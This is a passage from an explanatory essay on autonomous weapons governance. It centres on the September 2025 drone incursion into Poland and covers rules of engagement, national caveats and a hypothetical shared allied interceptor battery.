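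The positions of some large states are harder to classify. China welcomed the experts' report and supports developing rules within the convention. Its defence ministry said in March 2026 that weapons must remain under human control, according to Outlook India (2026). India wants to address the use and effects of autonomous weapons without a blanket prohibition on military AI. In its address to the conference's preparatory committee, Britain praised the report and asked for a mandate that could command broad support, but it did not call for a treaty.

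The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, but not all autonomous weapons. Its legal official Cordula Droege described the aim as "red lines that should never be crossed" in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. In ICRC (2026), published before the September session, the organisation also proposes restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military objectives "by nature".

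That last restriction would limit what the captain could add to her target library. An army fuel tanker is military by nature, so she could add it. A farmer's lorry that carries ammunition for one night is a lawful target because of its use, but under the ICRC's rule only a person could select it. The enemy could exploit this by moving ammunition in farm lorries. However, the drones' software would never have to infer from a lorry's appearance what its driver was doing, the task at which it would be least reliable.

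If the convention fails again in 2028, supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where one opponent cannot block a text. Governments negotiated outside the convention to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, although the United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A new treaty could still affect the forces of countries that did not join, because an ally that had joined might refuse to share target data with drones whose settings the treaty forbade.

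## Allied air defence against drones over Poland in September 2025

The Geneva talks concern weapons used in war, but Poland was at peace when about 20 drones flew into its airspace on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, during a Russian air attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. The defence was a coalition operation, with forces from several NATO countries acting under a mixture of national and allied rules. It was also a grey-zone operation, since Russia rejected the accusations and neither side treated the incursion as the start of a war. West and colleagues advise commanders to be selective about adapting their systems in both coalition and grey-zone operations. There is no report that anyone altered a weapon's software that night, but Polish commanders gave their pilots advance permission to fire.

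### The drones, the defenders and the damage

The drones began to cross the border at about 11:30 p.m., many of them from Belarus, and Polish authorities reported the last incursion at 6:30 a.m., according to the defence news site TWZ.

Polish officials have given different counts of the incursion. Foreign Minister Sikorski reported 19 breaches, which he said Polish and NATO air forces judged deliberate (*Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, 2025). A presidential adviser spoke of 21 drones, according to the trade news site DroneXL (2026). General Maciej Klisz, the operational commander of Poland's armed forces, later counted 23 objects (Polskie Radio, *Polish general says dozens of Russian drones headed toward Poland*, 2025). Prosecutors eventually put the total above 30. The figures are not fully comparable, because one drone can cross a border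 twice and, according to Klisz, media reports sometimes counted fragments of the same drone separately.

Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s fired on the drones. An Italian early warning aircraft supported them, a tanker refuelled aircraft in the air, and German Patriot batteries in Poland went on high alert. No American military aircraft took part, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Fighters Shoot Down Russian Drones Over Poland*. The Dutch jets had arrived nine days earlier. The Dutch Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence's letter to parliament, *Situatie in Oekraïne* (2025), describes a deployment of up to four F-35s, shared with Norway.

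The fighters shot down at least three and probably four of the 23 drones. The defenders did not try to hit everything, and General Wiesław Kukuła, the chief of the Polish general staff, said they ignored the smallest objects and concentrated on missiles and drones with warheads. That rule is sensible but hard to apply in the dark. According to Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025), the drones that investigators first examined in the Lublin region were decoys without explosives. Klisz disputed that the drones were harmless, citing Ukrainian information that Russia had been fitting explosives even to decoys. Both accounts may be right, since Klisz was describing Russian practice and the prosecutors were describing particular wrecks.

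A house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof, but nobody was hurt. Officials first suspected debris from a drone. Polish media then reported that an air-to-air missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house, and Poland was still investigating a week later, according to Arab News. Dutch F-35s carry the same type of missile, according to TWZ's *Poland Investigating Whether Its F-16’s AIM-120 Missile Destroyed A Home*. If the reports about the F-16 are correct, a defending aircraft caused the best-known damage of the night, which would have been much worse if the missile had exploded.

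### Who could order a pilot to fire

Kukuła said that Polish pilots "already had consent to destroy (targets) if a threat to Poland arose." He also said, in Polskie Radio's *Army chief says Belarus warned Poland of incoming drones during Russian airstrike* (2025), that Klisz set the priorities at the Air Operations Center and that the politicians present "did not interfere". The Operational Command said in a statement carried by MILMAG that its commander decided to neutralise the objects that could pose a threat.

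Klisz therefore did something similar to setting a mission parameter. He chose which kinds of object to attack, and the pilots judged whether a particular object qualified, without having to consult a minister each time.

The Dutch pilots were also in another chain of command. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's internal note *Inzet Nederlandse F-35’s in Polen voor NSATU* (2025) gives Poland's consent as the legal basis for their deployment. They were there to protect a NATO mission that sends equipment to Ukraine, and they followed that mission's rules of engagement. NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) commanded them, and the alliance's air headquarters directed their flights. The note, written two months before the incursion, already names drones and cruise missiles as the main threats.

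According to a US military page from Joint Base San Antonio, SACEUR, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, later testified that the Dutch F-35s had shot down multiple drones under NATO command and control. His testimony is consistent with the Polish account if Klisz identified the threats and NATO directed the Dutch jets against them. No public account makes clear who gave the Dutch pilots their final clearance, and Poland has classified the full analysis of the night.

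The uncertainty would have mattered if a Dutch missile had killed someone in Wyryki, because Polish and Dutch investigators would have wanted to know whose rules the pilot had followed, who had identified the target, and who could have stopped the shot.

### Peacetime law and wartime settings

A state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over its airspace under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Foreign military aircraft, with or without a pilot, need permission to enter. Poland therefore has a right to act against an intruder, but these rules do not specify how much force it may use. Countries also agreed in 1984 not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

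The right of self-defence is a separate justification, which Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice has distinguished armed attacks from less serious uses of force. A single unarmed decoy would probably not be an armed attack, but 20 drones carrying explosives might be. Poland could rely on its sovereignty to defend its own airspace, so it did not have to resolve this question. It would have needed the right of self-defence to bomb a launch site in Russia. Poland requested consultations with its allies under Article 4 of the NATO treaty and did not invoke Article 5, which treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all.

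Rules of engagement turn these principles into tests that a pilot can apply. American rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent as the threat of an imminent one. Other countries define the terms somewhat differently. A drone strike on a power station is a hostile act, but hostile intent is harder to judge because the pilot must infer it from the drone's type, course, speed and surroundings. With a crewed aircraft, the pilot can call on the radio, fly alongside and see whether it turns away. NATO's rules are confidential but reportedly follow this sequence, with force as a last resort except in self-defence. A pilot can learn very little from a Shahed's silence because it cannot answer the radio.

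Intent can also be the wrong test for deciding whether to shoot down a drone. On 7 May 2026 two drones that were probably Ukrainian entered Latvia, and one crashed at a fuel depot. The incident led Latvia's prime minister and defence minister to resign. The Dutch foreign minister, Berendsen (2026), told parliament that his government saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's explanation that Russian jamming was responsible. Nobody in Kyiv meant to attack Latvia, but a drone full of explosives above a fuel depot is just as dangerous when it is there by accident. A pilot could defend shooting it down as a way to protect the people below, without deciding that it was hostile.

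Domestic law sets further limits. A 1990 border protection act requires the operational commander to estimate and minimise the danger to civilians, infrastructure and military sites whenever Polish forces may need to use weapons, according to a letter to parliament by Bejda (2026), a secretary of state in Poland's defence ministry. In an earlier letter, Bejda explains that military police collected wreckage from 24 places for a criminal investigation. The suspected offence, under criminal and aviation law, is endangering life or property by flying drones across the border without permission.

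An autonomy setting that is lawful in war may be unlawful in peacetime. In war, the rule of proportionality can permit an attack expected to kill some civilians. The European Convention on Human Rights permits lethal force in peacetime only when it is absolutely necessary for a few purposes, such as protecting someone from unlawful violence. The European Court of Human Rights also examines whether the authorities planned the operation to minimise danger to bystanders. A battery at war might be allowed to shoot at every enemy drone it detected. In peacetime, firing at an armed drone about to hit a block of flats could meet the convention's standard, but firing at a polystyrene decoy over a village probably could not.

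The danger of automatic fire also depends on how much civilian traffic is nearby. Suppose that 3,000 civilian flights a day pass through a battery's coverage, and its software misidentifies one in 100,000 of them as an attack drone. If the battery fired automatically, it would shoot at about 11 civilian aircraft a year. In a war zone with no civilian traffic, the same error rate might hurt nobody. Poland reduced this danger for a few hours during the incursion by closing the airspace over several airports, but a country cannot close its airports every night.

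### National caveats

A government may add its own limits to the alliance's rules. According to DroneXL, NATO's force in Afghanistan worked for more than a decade under dozens of national caveats on which troops could fight, where and how. In September 2025 a senior officer told Defense One (2025) that some countries policing NATO's airspace had legal limits, while others had administrative limits and needed political approval.

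In many coalition air operations, each country posts a representative, whom officers call the "red card holder", at the operations centre. The representative can refuse a task on behalf of the country's aircraft if it conflicts with that country's law or policy. This lets governments lend their forces without giving up control over them. It works well for an air strike planned the day before, but is much less useful against a drone that will reach a city in four minutes, because the representative has to understand the task, compare it with the national rules and perhaps call their government.

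Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson quoted in RUSI's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), says that air defence needs greater clarity about these limits. This is a more modest aim than abolishing them, but it may help a good deal. If a country declares in advance that its aircraft may not fire over towns, a controller can send another country's jet. When the weapon is automated, someone also has to enter the limit as a setting, such as a no-fire area around the town.

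### Three allies sharing one interceptor system

Suppose three fictional allies, Alba, Borea and Cora, take turns operating a battery of interceptor drones beside a power station. The host country accepts all three allies' rules. Alba permits automatic fire at uncrewed aircraft. Borea requires an operator to approve each shot. Cora forbids fire over towns but allows automatic fire elsewhere.

Ten attack drones approach the power station together at 180 kilometres per hour, or 3 kilometres a minute. The radar detects them 20 kilometres away. A town lies under their route, between 14 and 8 kilometres from the power station. The interceptors fly at 5 kilometres a minute and always hit, but they must hit the drones at least 2 kilometres from the power station to keep debris off it.

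If the battery launches when the drones are d kilometres away, the interceptors and drones close at 8 kilometres a minute and meet at a distance of 5d/8. If it launches immediately, with the drones at 20 kilometres, they collide 12.5 kilometres out, above the town. To avoid collisions over the town, Cora's crew must wait until the drones are 12.8 kilometres away, which is 2.4 minutes after detection. Borea's operator needs a minute for each approval. By the time he approves the sixth shot, the drones are 2 kilometres away and the collision would be too close to the power station.

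| Rules in force | Drones shot down | Wrecks falling on the town | Drones reaching the power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alba | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Borea | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Cora | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Strictest combination | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The allies could agree to use the strictest combination on every shift, with an operator approving each shot and no fire over the town. All crews could train on one set of rules, and nobody would have to change a setting at a handover. But five drones would reach the power station no matter who was on duty, and Alba and Cora would lose protection that their own laws allow.

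With separate national settings, the battery would stop all ten drones on two shifts out of three. An enemy who learned the rota could attack during Borea's shift. Residents of the town might also wonder why wreckage may fall on them only when certain foreign crews are on duty.

Cora's result looks best in the table, but the calculation assumes that all ten objects are attack drones. If one is a light aircraft with a dead transponder, Borea's operator has a chance to notice, while the other two crews may find out only after firing. Where the drones are intercepted also matters. If the radar had detected them at 24 kilometres, Alba's automatic fire would have met them 15 kilometres out, before they reached the town. A government that approves automatic fire at a site should therefore ask how far away the radar there can detect a low-flying drone.

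A better arrangement would divide the rules by whom they protect. The no-fire area protects residents, who are there during every shift, so all three allies should adopt it. Borea imposes the approval of each shot on its own soldiers, and this rule could apply only when they are in charge. The battery would then be weaker on Borea's shift, but Alba or Cora could keep a second crew on call for a large raid.

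When each country has its own settings, handover is the most dangerous moment. Suppose Alba's crew leaves the battery on automatic and Borea's crew takes over without changing the mode. The battery may then fire in a way that Borea's government has forbidden, while Borea's soldiers are operating it. The system could prevent this by holding fire whenever a new crew logs in, until the crew's officer loads their country's approved settings and reads them aloud. If this takes a minute, an approaching drone comes 3 kilometres closer, so crews should not hand over during a raid. The crew that launches an interceptor should also remain responsible for it until it hits or lands.

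Updates would cause a similar problem, because Borea's lawyers may not have reviewed a model that Alba's engineers have just retrained. The battery could store the old and new versions and load the one each country has approved. But the crews would then have to remember that the battery recognises slightly different things on different shifts.

### An Australian essay on using a partner's system

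An essay published in 2026 by The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander in this position. A model supplied by a coalition partner recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. A partner's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours building the case for it. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and asks a legal officer, who has 30 seconds to advise, whether they are operating to the partner's standard or their own.

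The commander authorises the strike, which goes as planned, and then thinks about it for six months. The scene has no date or place and cannot be checked, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. It concerns a strike on a target list, but a drone crew using an ally's software could face the same difficulty with even less information.

The essay argues that, in practice, Australian commanders work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. American policy refers to appropriate human judgment, British policy to appropriate human oversight, and NATO's principles to judgment and care. All rest on much the same law of armed conflict but imply different procedures, training and records. Australia has not published its own operational standard, but its commanders answer to Australian law, including the law of command responsibility, whichever country supplied the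 model.

The confidence score helps little, because nobody can check in 90 seconds how often recommendations with that score were wrong in similar conditions.

The essay offers five draft procedures for units to try. In one, the operator announces the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising anything. This takes little effort and could reveal that the partner has replaced the model since yesterday. Another procedure flags recommendations when the data came from a partner or the model has recently changed. Flagged strikes can still go ahead, but they are recorded more fully and reviewed later.

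The remaining procedures require a second person's approval for some strikes, a script of five questions for the legal officer, and a review afterwards. The script includes a good question about whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike regardless of the partner's standard. But asking and answering five questions in 30 seconds leaves only six seconds for each. A lawyer could settle most of them before the shift by reading the partner's test results and agreeing on which recommendations need further checks.

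In September 2025, Poland's commanders also relied on an ally's F-35s, which Kukuła called "a game changer" because their sensors detected objects that ground radars could not detect. A Polish officer who acted on such a detection had no independent radar track to compare it with. If this happens again, the officer should at least know how reliably the aircraft identifies small, slow drones.

### Changes to authority after the incursion

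NATO launched Eastern Sentry on 12 September 2025. The operation covers the alliance's eastern side and first focused on air defence, especially against drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Grynkewich described it as an integrated approach that would go beyond separate national air policing missions, in which fighters mainly identify and escort intruders. Defense One (2025) reported that Britain, Denmark, France and Germany had already sent forces.

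Bejda writes that Poland's operational commander has since also shortened reaction times and changed the rules for using weapons, but gives no details. Quicker permission to fire helps only if a drone has been detected, and his letter says that military radars failed to detect the objects in most of the airspace violations that parliament had asked about.

In November 2025 Poland and Romania began to introduce Merops, an American system of small interceptor drones that can navigate with their own software when jamming cuts satellite signals and radio links. Cost is a strong reason to buy such weapons. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, has complained about using missiles that cost half a million or a million dollars to shoot down drones worth one or two thousand. Cheap interceptors would also remove one reason for restraint. A pilot with a few expensive missiles has to ignore the smallest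 objects, but a crew with a hundred interceptors could fire at all of them, including some that are not drones.

In September 2025 Lithuania's parliament approved a plan for its armed forces to shoot down drones that violate its airspace, according to Breaking Defense. Romania adopted a law in 2025 that lets its forces destroy drones over its territory in peacetime. Germany's constitution restricts the use of soldiers at home, but in late 2025 the government proposed letting the armed forces shoot down drones in support of the police. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the air force to destroy a hijacked airliner. The court held that deliberately killing the passengers would violate their dignity. That objection does not apply to an uncrewed aircraft, but the court also found that the federal parliament had lacked the power to pass the law.

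Forces with the legal power to shoot down a drone may still fail to stop it. On 29 May 2026 a Russian drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați after about four minutes in Romanian airspace. A woman suffered burns and her son needed treatment. Romanian law already allowed the country's forces to shoot, but they still had to detect the drone, identify it, get a weapon into position and decide whether the wreckage would do less harm than the drone.

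The largest shift in authority came at NATO's summit in Ankara in July 2026. Before the summit, DroneXL, citing Politico, described a plan to let SACEUR move air defences between countries and set alert levels without each government's formal approval. Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* (2026) reports that the summit went further for the Baltic states, where SACEUR now holds engagement authority for the air defence mission and delegates it to pilots through an air operations centre at Uedem, Germany.

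If this account is correct, a pilot over Lithuania may now have, on a standing basis, the kind of authority that Polish pilots received for one night in September 2025. It is less clear how many national caveats the allies have given up, and a pilot whose government forbids a shot may still have to refuse it. There is no sign that the summit allowed anyone to pass the decision from the pilot to software.

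### Escalation and time

Supporters of central control worry about escalation. Clingendael's *What the Russian drone incursion into Poland means for NATO* (2025) argues that Russia uses incursions to probe the alliance's defences and test its unity, and that NATO must deter Russia while managing the risk of escalation. A headquarters may know that diplomats are talking to Moscow, or that three similar incidents have occurred that evening, while a captain at the border sees only one aircraft. In September 2025 three armed Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, which was long enough to consult higher command. Shooting one down could have killed a Russian pilot and brought the two sides much closer to war.

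Supporters of local authority argue that there is often no time to consult political leaders. *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, says that modern engagements leave no room for "burdensome political approval cycles" and calls on governments to adapt the rules beforehand. In the four minutes before the strike on Galați, a drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour would have covered 12 kilometres. If a commander had spent three of those minutes reaching a minister, a fighter pilot would have had one minute left to find a safe place to fire.

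These arguments apply to different aircraft, so an alliance can accept much of both. Grynkewich has said that shooting down an uncrewed drone is a much easier decision than shooting down a crewed aircraft, which carries a greater risk of escalation. He would still want to know where the drone is, what it threatens, and who is underneath it. Governments could reasonably let the pilot or battery commander decide whether to fire at drones, subject to no-fire areas and other limits set in advance, and keep decisions about crewed aircraft at a higher level except in immediate self-defence.

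That division depends on telling drones from crewed aircraft. During the alarm in Scandinavia that autumn, several reported drones turned out to be conventional aircraft. A crew that is unsure whether an aircraft has anyone on board should have to treat it as crewed, even if this sometimes lets a drone through.
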